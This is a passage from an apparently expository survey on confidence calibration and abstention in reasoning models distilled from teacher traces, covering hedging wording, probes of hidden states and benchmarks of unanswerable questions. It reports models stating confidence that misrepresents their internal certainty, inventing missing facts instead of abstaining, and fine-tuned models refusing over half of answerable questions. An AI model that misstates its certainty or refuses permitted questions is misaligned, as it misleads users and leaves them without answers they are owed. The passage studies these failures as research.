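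The three estimates often disagree about the same trace. Across steps, the rank correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence was 0.445 for token probabilities, 0.210 for hidden states and 0.163 for resampling. The 8-billion-parameter student was more faithful than QwQ-32B by the first two estimates but slightly less faithful by resampling. The hidden-state estimate was higher than the decisiveness of the wording in 65% of cases, which would mean that models usually sound less sure than they are. The resampling estimate was higher in about half of cases.

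The token-based scale is also somewhat arbitrary. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the other four share the remaining 0.01 equally, the score is 4.80, and dividing by 8 gives a confidence of only 0.60. A different divisor would change how faithful every model appears, so changes in these scores are more informative than their levels.

### The wording of teachers and students

Gani and colleagues used token probabilities to compare the 8-billion-parameter student with R1 on HLE and SuperGPQA. The student's decisiveness was 0.680 on HLE and 0.741 on SuperGPQA, and its internal confidence was 0.726 and 0.843, respectively. R1 scored lower on both measures in both tests, although it answered more questions correctly. This agrees with Zeng and colleagues' results for stated confidence.

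The faithfulness scores alone do not show this difference. The student scored 0.785 on HLE against R1's 0.736, and the two were nearly equal on SuperGPQA, at 0.766 and 0.769. The student scored well because it expressed high confidence and its internal confidence was also high. One weakness of the comparison is that the student learned from R1-0528, while the teacher tested was a compressed version of the original R1.

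The study also compared two instruction-tuned models with versions of them fine-tuned on SYNTHETIC-1, Prime Intellect's collection of R1 traces. Each cell gives the score before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and test | Decisiveness | Confidence, token probabilities | Confidence, hidden states | Faithfulness, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.775 → 0.842 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.781 → 0.664 |
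| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.739 → 0.787 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.797 → 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.964 → 0.874 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.900 → 0.767 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.909 → 0.822 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.854 → 0.682 |

The models' wording became much more hesitant, but their internal confidence stayed high. Measured by token probabilities, it rose in Llama and fell by about nine points in Qwen, far less than the fall in decisiveness. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making them less certain internally.

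That conclusion doesn't mean the training made calibration worse, because the study reports no accuracy for these models and the starting models may have been far too assertive. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a decisiveness of 0.959 on hard graduate-level questions, so more hesitant wording could have better matched its chance of being right.

The scoring may also exaggerate the change. Gani and colleagues rate every step, including those that only ask a question or propose a check, and in one example from their rating instructions, a pair of plain questions scores 0.011. A student that explores many options and then states its answer firmly would still get a low average. It is unclear how far the result applies to filtered traces, because Gani and colleagues describe the training set as the full collection of two million traces, including those that failed Prime Intellect's checks.

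Gani and colleagues tried prompts instructing the models to express their own degree of uncertainty, but these barely changed average faithfulness. One of the prompts raised the 8-billion-parameter student's AIME accuracy from 62.8% to 77.2%, so it did affect the model's reasoning.

### What instruction tuning had already done

A student that starts from an instruction-tuned model may inherit overconfidence from that earlier training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The models answered directly, and confidence was the probability they assigned to each answer letter.

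Average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193 with instruction tuning, and to 0.220 when the prompt also used the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's turns from the model's. Calibration worsened even though average accuracy rose by almost five points. The rise in ECE ranged from 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B. The two Qwen3 models in the study had also learned to reason during post-training, so their results combine the effects of instruction tuning and reasoning training.

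Stated confidence was also less well calibrated after instruction tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model for a percentage for each answer option in turn, and average ECE rose from 0.39 in the pretrained models to 0.61 in the instruction-tuned models with the chat template. These figures are high partly because three of the four options are always wrong, but they still show that pretrained models state poorly calibrated percentages even when their token probabilities are well calibrated.

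Part of the overconfidence depends on whether the answer appears to be the model's own. The instruction-tuned models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer, depending on the method, when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in the user's. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. A study that has a student rate an answer it has just given may therefore find more overconfidence than one that presents the answer as someone else's.

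One of the six pairs includes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a starting model in the SYNTHETIC-1 comparison. Its ECE was 0.167, compared with 0.066 for its pretrained version. A student could therefore be better calibrated than this starting model but still much worse calibrated than the pretrained version.

The results also strengthen the earlier doubt about DeepSeek's Qwen students. The baselines they are usually compared with went through instruction tuning and the students did not, so part of the students' advantage in ECE may not come from the traces.

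### Measurements against the pretrained model

Few studies compare a student with the pretrained model it came from. Yao and colleagues did so for two students, using agreement confidence on TriviaQA. The ECE of DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter Qwen student was only 0.015 higher than its pretrained model's. Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.183, which was 0.073 higher than its pretrained model's.

Lower accuracy could explain the small rise in DeepSeek's student, which got 58.6% of the questions right, compared with 64.3% for its pretrained model. It can't explain the larger rise in Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy improved from 60.6% to 62.3%. However, Qwen3-14B may not have been trained by distillation alone. Yao and colleagues classify it as trained only by SFT, while Xie and colleagues report that the Qwen3 models finish their training with reinforcement learning.

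The pretrained model is also an imperfect baseline. In this study it answered after seeing three examples, without a long trace, so it differed from the student in both its training and how it answered. Having it reason step by step doesn't solve this, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that doing so makes pretrained models underconfident on maths. A student whose samples agreed more often could then have a lower ECE than the pretrained model just because it was more confident.

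Some calibration methods have the pretrained model assign probabilities to the answers of its post-trained version. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this on Qwen3 models, with and without the reasoning trace in the input. On every model and dataset, the resulting confidence was worse than agreement among the reasoning model's own samples, probably because long traces differ too much from the text the pretrained model learned from.

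The table below lists these comparisons alongside the main ones from earlier sections. Students marked "Pretrained" started from a pretrained base model; the others started from instruction-tuned or otherwise post-trained models.

| Student | Starting model | Teacher | Signal | Direction of change | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (pretrained) | R1 | Stated confidence | Higher ECE than R1 on all six benchmarks | Zeng and colleagues |
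| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B (pretrained) | R1 | Agreement | ECE up 0.015 from starting model | Yao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base (pretrained) | Larger reasoning models | Agreement | ECE up 0.073 from starting model | Yao and colleagues |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base (pretrained) | R1-0528 | Wording and token-level | More decisive and more confident than R1 | Gani and colleagues |
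| SYNTHETIC-1 Llama | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | R1 | Wording and token-level | Wording more hesitant, confidence up | Gani and colleagues |
| SYNTHETIC-1 Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1 | Wording and token-level | Wording more hesitant, confidence down but above 0.8 | Gani and colleagues |
| SFT model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Token-level, before reasoning | AUROC down from 0.594 to 0.526 | Li and colleagues |
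| OpenThinker2-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1 | Stated confidence | AUROC up | Devic and colleagues |
| SFT model with self-evaluation examples | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Itself | Token-level | ECE down from 0.163 to 0.034 | Xie and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B after on-policy distillation | Qwen3-8B | Itself, with extra information | Stated confidence | Confidence up, ECE down from 0.587 to 0.486 | Zhang and colleagues |

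ECE rose in the two rows that compare the student with a pretrained starting model and fell in the two that compare it with a post-trained one. The baseline could explain this split, since a model that is already overconfident has more room to improve. But the two groups also used different signals and training, and none of these studies compared a student's stated confidence with that of its pretrained starting model.

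## What happens on questions that have no answer

A model can respond reasonably to a hard factual question by guessing and stating low confidence, because the guess may be right. Other questions have no right answer, because they leave out a fact, assume something false or ask about something nobody knows. A model handles these well only if it abstains, asks for the missing fact or corrects the question. Filtered traces give it no practice at this. In direct comparisons, two student models abstained much less often than the instruction-tuned models they started from. This is a change in behavior, which may or may not reflect a change in how confident the models are.

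### Kinds of unanswerable question

The right response depends on why a question has no answer. If a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, the model should ask for it. Someone who asks when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* relies on a false premise, and the model should point out that Mark Twain wrote it. One small model, OLMo 7B Instruct, replied that Orwell began the book in 1938 and finished it in 1939. If someone asks which country will host the 2050 Olympics, the answer is unknown, and no further detail from the user would help.

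These examples come from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers six types of question. Its other three types are questions about events after a model's training data ends, questions of opinion, and unclear requests, such as asking when "we" last missed a basketball tournament.

### Two students and their starting models

Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and assembled a benchmark of 20, including modified versions of well-known maths and science tests. It contains answerable questions and more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. They count a response as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer, for example by admitting ignorance, adding caveats or asking for clarification. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct labels the responses automatically, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a test sample.

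The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, was close to 1 on most datasets, so the models rarely declined questions they should have answered.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
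| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Each student appears below its starting model, so the differences show the effect of fine-tuning on traces. Recall fell by 0.20 for the first student and 0.28 for the second. The average drop is 0.24, or 24 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as a 24% drop. Relative to their starting models, the students lost 30% and 39% of their abstentions.

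Model size affected recall far less. Llama 3.1 Instruct had a recall of 0.66 with 8 billion parameters and 0.68 with 405 billion. The R1 student had the highest accuracy of the 20 models in the study but one of the lowest recalls.

### Maths problems with the facts removed

The students trained mostly on maths, science and code, so they might notice missing facts there even if they miss them elsewhere. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues took problems from GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and the maths parts of MMLU that give context before the final question. They kept each original and added a copy without the context. They also used UMWP, an existing set of unanswerable maths word problems.

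Both students abstained less than their starting models on these sets too. Llama 3.3 already answered more than 97% of the answerable GSM8K and UMWP questions correctly, so its student had almost no room to improve in accuracy. The student's accuracy fell slightly, and its abstention recall fell substantially.

One of the stripped MMLU questions asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground. It gives four possible answers but not the ladder's length or the speed of its base. In its trace, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing and tried several lengths. None of them led to a listed answer, but it still chose 6√2.

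When Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning traces at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer, higher limits improved accuracy on the answerable questions, but abstention stayed about level on GSM8K and got worse on UMWP. The R1 student showed a similar trade-off on GPQA and MMLU, while on the two easier sets it often stopped before 512 tokens. These results resemble Mei and colleagues' finding that extra reasoning raises a model's confidence even on questions it never gets right.

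The pattern did not clearly hold for OpenAI's o1. Its recall on GPQA was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. Its recall on GSM8K and MMLU changed by at most 0.03.

### Which stage of training lowers abstention

The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint of its Tülu 3 models after each training stage, which helps separate the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning (RL). The institute started from a pretrained Llama 3.1 model and applied SFT on instructions, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards. The table gives Kirichenko and colleagues' averages over the whole benchmark.

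| Checkpoint | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After SFT | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After RL | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Kirichenko and colleagues emphasize the drop in abstention after RL, but it is only 0.02 for the smaller model and 0.01 for the larger one. Both are less than a tenth of the average drop for the two students, which had SFT on traces and no RL of their own. Imitating traces can therefore reduce abstention much more than this RL stage did.

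SFT doesn't always lower abstention. In Tülu 3, it left average abstention recall almost unchanged at 8 billion parameters and raised it at 70 billion, but recall dropped sharply on questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too few questions of this type. If so, the content of the examples matters more than the training method. The evidence is indirect because Tülu 3's SFT data are general instructions rather than filtered reasoning traces. The data also include examples from one of the benchmark's sources, which could have raised Tülu 3's scores.

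The students' recalls of 0.46 and 0.43 are close to those of the pretrained Llama models. Fine-tuning on traces seems to have removed roughly as much abstention as instruction tuning usually adds. This matches OpenThinker2's loss of refusals on factual questions.

### A comparison that includes the teacher

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both R1 and its students in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. They made four sets of unanswerable problems. One set contains requests to evaluate formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(*a* + *b*). They made the SVAMP set by pairing stories with the wrong questions, and the GSM8K and MATH sets by removing a necessary fact from each problem. The table shows how often each model abstained.

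| Model | Formulas | SVAMP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 98.3% | 44.0% | 15.4% |
| s1.1-32B | 18.0% | 57.0% | 16.0% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.0% | 88.3% | 24.6% | 5.8% |
| R1 | 6.0% | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% |

The first two rows again compare a student, s1.1, with its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The student abstained much less than the starting model on three of the four sets. The R1 student's scores are less direct evidence because it started from a different model.

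R1 abstained less often than its student on every set, although R1's stated confidence was better calibrated than the student's in Zeng and colleagues' tests. Good calibration on answerable questions therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain when it should.

Fan and colleagues also showed that a student easily picks up the teacher's habit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of R1's responses to the unanswerable formulas, nearly all of which R1 had tried to answer. On GSM8K problems with a missing fact, the fine-tuned model abstained less than before and wrote much longer responses. Including unanswerable questions in the training data therefore doesn't help if the teacher handles them badly.

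### Newer reasoning models

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) published the most direct follow-up on newer models, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Olmo 3.1, Phi-4-mini and two Qwen3 models. They used 500 test questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from a source that pairs ordinary GSM8K problems with versions that lack one fact. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was.

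Even with this warning, all the reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The instruction-tuned models did better on unanswerable questions overall, due to the results in four of the six pairs. In a statistical model of the results, the difference between the two groups was 1.67 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 1.54 to 1.80), or a factor of about five in the odds.

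Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training, but the number measures how well the models answer relative to how well they abstain, so it would also rise if the training only improved their answers. The pairs also don't isolate the effect of filtered traces, because the only DeepSeek student among them, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, started from a pretrained model, but the researchers compare it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

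Eighty-three people who passed an attention check also sorted a sample of the questions into answerable and unanswerable ones. They recognized unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The reasoning models' traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, even though a model typically noted the missing fact within the first quarter of the trace.

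They then trained four reasoning models with GRPO to stop at that point. Let *n* be the number of sentences in a trace and *k* the position of the first sentence that notes missing information. The reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where acc is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise. If a model notes the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40, it earns 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it abstains immediately after sentence 10, it earns 1. A trace that never notes a gap gets no penalty for its length.

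About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. Abstention improved by an average of 14.7%, traces became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. The next table compares this reward with two simpler ones for the models with about 4 billion parameters, on AbstentionBench questions only. In each cell, the first score is for opinion questions and questions with a false premise, and the second is for all other questions.

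| Reward | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.64 / 0.72 |
| Correctness and early stopping | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.66 / 0.72 |
| Correctness and a length penalty | 0.73 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| Correctness only | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.56 / 0.69 |

The plain correctness reward increased abstention more than the new reward did, but it also lowered accuracy somewhat. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward can therefore train a model to abstain if the training set includes unanswerable questions and the reward counts abstaining on them as right.

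Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found the same for a DeepSeek student. GRPO on problems with missing premises raised R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's abstention rate on unanswerable test questions from 18.6% to 52.7%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's from 21.1% to 63.6%. Without such training, no model they tested, open or closed, abstained on more than 41.4% of these questions. Most of these 2026 results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models now in use.

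### Prompts that invite an answer

A model may fail to abstain because the prompt pushes it to answer. The stripped MMLU and GPQA questions list four options, none of which is "cannot tell". Kirichenko and colleagues also added "Final Answer:" between s1.1's reasoning and its response. When they used a system prompt instructing models to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, both reasoning models and other models abstained more, with no significant loss of precision.

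In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) measured the effect of such a prompt on Qwen3 reasoning models. Their two-sentence prompt tells the model to answer if the given information is sufficient and to abstain if it isn't. The 744 test questions cover maths, history and science, and 404 of them are unanswerable.

| Model | Abstention, no prompt | With the prompt | After training on one question, no prompt |
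|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 85.9% |

With the prompt, the models still wrongly declined fewer than 1% of the answerable questions. The last column comes from a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student model that is given the prompt. Training took only ten updates on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and repeated the training, Qwen3-4B abstained on 45.8% of the unanswerable questions, slightly less than before training.

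A model that learns this much from one problem probably had most of the ability already. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) found that instruction-tuned models also answer questions that they internally represent as impossible. This would mean that fine-tuning on traces mainly changed the distilled students' default response. However, Li and Gu can't confirm this because they did not test any models from before their reasoning training.

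DeepSeek's smaller student models often fail to abstain on unanswerable questions, even when told to. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told models to reply "I don't know" to any maths problem that lacked information or had no solution. On flawed competition problems, three students with 7 to 14 billion parameters abstained between 16.9% and 37.0% of the time, compared with 47.2% for Qwen3-8B and 54.2% for Qwen3-14B.

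### Token limits, judge errors and training data

Token limits could explain some of the failures. Kirichenko and colleagues gave each student about 4,000 tokens for its trace before asking for a final answer. In tests by Fan and colleagues, s1.1's responses to GSM8K problems with a missing fact averaged 5,024 tokens, so the 4,000-token limit probably cut off many traces before s1.1 reached a conclusion. But s1.1 also abstained far less than its starting model in Fan and colleagues' tests, where some models' responses averaged more than 9,000 tokens. On AbstentionBench, raising the limit didn't make s1.1 abstain more.

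Token limits also affect what counts as a failure. The models tested by Liu and colleagues had 10,000 tokens per response, and some repeated the same reasoning until they ran out. Such a run counts as a failure to abstain, but it is less harmful than an invented answer because the user can see that something went wrong.

Errors by the automatic judge more likely hide part of the drop in abstention than create it. On the human-labelled sample, the judge caught 83% of the real abstentions. Its other published scores imply that it also mistook about 9% of direct answers for abstentions. If a model's true abstention rate is *r*, the judge would then report

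$$0.83r + 0.09(1-r) = 0.09 + 0.74r$$

so a reported difference of 0.24 would correspond to a true difference of 0.24/0.74 = 0.32. This assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every model. The labelled responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model, so its error rates on the students' responses could be different. It is reassuring that Fan and colleagues found the same pattern with a different judge, GPT-4o.

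s1.1's abstention dropped sharply even though its training traces included many wrong answers, so a strict correctness filter can't have caused the drop. The R1 student, whose reasoning data did pass such a filter, lost less recall than s1.1. But the two students differ in size, starting model and amount of training data, so the comparison doesn't show that filtering helps. A more likely cause of the drop is that nearly all the reasoning examples in both training sets show a model working towards a definite answer.

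### Why abstention is not calibration

No answer to an unanswerable question can be right, so on a set of such questions ECE equals the model's average confidence, and AUROC can't be computed. A model that invents answers at 5% confidence is much better calibrated than one that does so at 95%, even though neither declines any questions. AbstentionBench didn't measure confidence, so it can't show which of these two models the students resemble.

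Whether a model should abstain depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on its confidence. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *w*, and abstaining is worth 0. With a chance *p* of being right, answering is worth *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) on average, so the model should answer only if

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. If the penalty is four times the reward, the threshold is 80%. If right answers earn 1 and everything else earns 0, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. A model could therefore have well-calibrated confidence and still answer almost everything, because its training never made a wrong answer worse than no answer.

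Conversely, a model can abstain more without judging its own answers any better. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested this on models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, including two Trust-Align models, which their developers had fine-tuned to abstain. Each table cell gives the original model's score first and the fine-tuned model's second.

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy over all answerable questions | Accuracy on attempted answerable questions |
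|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% / 89.3% | 49.1% / 22.7% | 50.3% / 52.2% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% / 89.7% | 57.9% / 24.5% | 60.5% / 57.4% |

The fine-tuned models declined nearly nine in ten unanswerable questions, but they also declined more than half of the answerable ones. They were about as accurate as before on the answerable questions they attempted. The smaller model declined 395 answerable questions. Its original version had answered 43.2% of those correctly, not far below the 49.1% it scored on all answerable questions. The extra refusals therefore did little to separate the questions the smaller model would have got wrong from those it would have got right.

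## Whether the model's doubt is lost or only left unsaid

A model that states 90% confidence in a wrong answer may have no internal signal that distinguishes that answer from a right one, or it may have the signal but not express it in its output. Fine-tuning on filtered traces could cause either problem. Training on traces that all end in a definite, correct answer might remove the signal, or it might only teach the model to end every trace confidently. Output and internal state can change separately. Training on R1 traces made two models' wording more hesitant while their token-level confidence stayed high.

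If fine-tuning changed only the confidence the model expresses, a simple classifier applied to its internal activations should pick out likely errors, and a little retraining should bring the doubt back into its answers. No way of reading the model's internal state should recover the information about likely errors if fine-tuning erased it. The classifier could succeed even if some of that information was lost, so measuring a loss requires comparing the model before and after fine-tuning.

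### How a linear probe works

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In Qwen3-14B, the list has 5,120 numbers. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. For a hidden state *h*, weights *w* and a constant *b*, the probability that the answer is right is

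$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

In an invented example, the hidden state has only two numbers, *h* = (2, −1). If *w* = (0.8, 0.5) and *b* = −0.4, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7, and the probability is 0.67.

Researchers fit the weights by collecting answers from the model, marking each one right or wrong, and choosing the *w* and *b* that best predict the marks. The model's own parameters stay fixed. A weighted sum can do very little computing, so if a probe works, the model probably represented the information already. A probe's failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since it could be present in a form that a weighted sum misses.

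### Hidden states compared with stated confidence

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compared a probe with stated confidence in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of short factual questions. The models reasoned, then gave an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The probe used the hidden state just before the answer, after the trace had ended. The researchers fitted it on TriviaQA alone and applied it unchanged to the other three sets. They did the same with a rule that rescales the stated numbers without changing their order. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

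| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, stated and rescaled | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.267 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.245 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.310 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.705 |

The probe's low ECE on TriviaQA is weak evidence, because fitting the probe required correctness labels that the model didn't have when it stated its confidence, and the rescaling rule did just as well once it had labels too. The other three sets are better evidence, because the rescaled numbers there were still far too high while the probe's ECE stayed below 0.08. The probe also had the higher AUROC on all four sets, which rescaling can't achieve. The hidden states therefore contained information about likely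 errors that the stated number left out. For Ministral, too, the probe did better than stated confidence on every score and every set.

### Retraining the model to state the probe's score

The next experiment tests the prediction about retraining. The researchers sampled 20 traces for each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions and replaced the confidence in each trace with the probe's score. In one trace, Qwen3-14B gave York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The right answer is Glasgow. The researchers changed 85 to 66 and left the answer and reasoning unchanged. A judge model then selected traces whose wording still fitted the new number, and the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-14B-Base on 10,000 of them. They didn't filter for correctness, so wrong answers like York stayed in.

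They also trained students with other confidence labels. The last two columns are averages over the three sets that played no part in training.

| Model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-14B | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Student, stated numbers left unchanged | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Student, share of samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
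| Student, probe's score | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Original model retrained on the probe's score | 0.031 | 0.926 | 0.135 | 0.774 |

Copying the traces with their original numbers hardly changed calibration, so the improvement came from the new labels. The last row is the most direct test of whether doubt was only left unsaid, because the training starts from the reasoning model itself. But that training took about 625 updates, with labels from a probe fitted to right and wrong answers, so the model could have learned a new way to estimate its accuracy rather than learned to state an estimate it already had.

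The row for the share of right samples helps to separate these explanations. That share is a more accurate estimate than the probe's score of how often the model solves a question. If the student only needed good labels to learn which questions are hard, it should have done better with the share than with the score, but its ECE on the other sets was twice as high. The researchers suggest that a student can learn to reproduce the probe's score on new questions because the score depends only on what the hidden state contains. The share also varies in ways the hidden state doesn't reflect, and a student can only memorize that variation.

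In a further test, the researchers kept the values of the share-based labels but assigned them to traces in the order of the probe's scores. ECE on the other sets fell from 0.228 to 0.145, so most of the probe's advantage came from how it ranked the traces. This favours the view that the student learned to state something the model already represented. The researchers didn't fit a probe to Qwen3-14B-Base, so their results can't show whether reasoning training had weakened the signal.

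### Stated confidence that bunches at high values

A model's stated confidence can't convey much doubt if the model almost never gives low numbers. Before calibration training, the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested rarely stated a confidence below 0.5, and they mostly gave the same few high values whether their answers were right or wrong. Reinforcement learning with a reward for calibrated confidence didn't fully correct this. A Qwen3-8B model trained that way was 39.1 percentage points less accurate on MinervaMath than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

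Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only the numbers a model tries. Let the model state confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, let $u_i = -\mathbb{E}[(c_i - z)^2]$ be the expected reward for that number, where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *J* be the average reward. If $\eta_i$ is the raw score that the model turns into $\pi_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

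Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 98% of its samples and 0.30 in the other 2%. The expected rewards are −0.63 and −0.21, so 0.30 is much better, but the gradient of expected reward with respect to the raw score for 0.30 is only 0.008. If the model used the two numbers equally often, the gradient would be 0.106, about 13 times as large. SFT doesn't have this weakness. When the target is 0.30, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the same raw score is $1 - \pi_i = 0.98$, so the gradient is largest for numbers the model rarely uses.

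CalibSFT, a fine-tuning stage whose confidence targets are based on sampled attempts, uses this property by drawing the same number of examples for each target value. The table shows Qwen3-8B's averages over eight maths benchmarks and eight others, most of them factual.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
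| RL with a reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |

On maths, the subject of the training questions, CalibSFT not only lowered the model's stated confidence but also made it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar kinds of question, ECE and AUROC both fell, so the model stated lower confidence without becoming better at identifying its errors. If the model's doubt had already been fully formed and only left unsaid, teaching it to use the whole confidence scale should have improved the separation on both kinds of question. The model could instead have newly learned which maths problems are hard.

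The bunching may also arise because the stated number reflects the model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide separately whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four non-reasoning models, stated confidence predicted this later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher on a ten-class scale. For answer-token probability, the same difference was close to zero or negative in most cases.

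Such a difference could arise if the model withheld every answer whose confidence fell below some threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. The main pattern also appeared in four reasoning models, though none was a distilled student. If it holds for students, their stated confidence could be high because they tend to stand by an answer, regardless of the evidence for or against it in their hidden states.

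### Unanswerable questions that models recognize and still answer

When Liu and colleagues gave flawed maths problems to reasoning models, including three of DeepSeek's students, the models failed to abstain in two ways. Some responses included an invented fact in place of the missing one. In a problem about buying an appliance, for example, one model added a handling charge that was not in the problem. Other responses repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens. One kept returning to an undefined operation and included a remark that information might be missing, but never reached the conclusion that the problem had no answer. Similarly, s1.1's response to AbstentionBench's ladder problem mentioned the missing length, but the model did not abstain.

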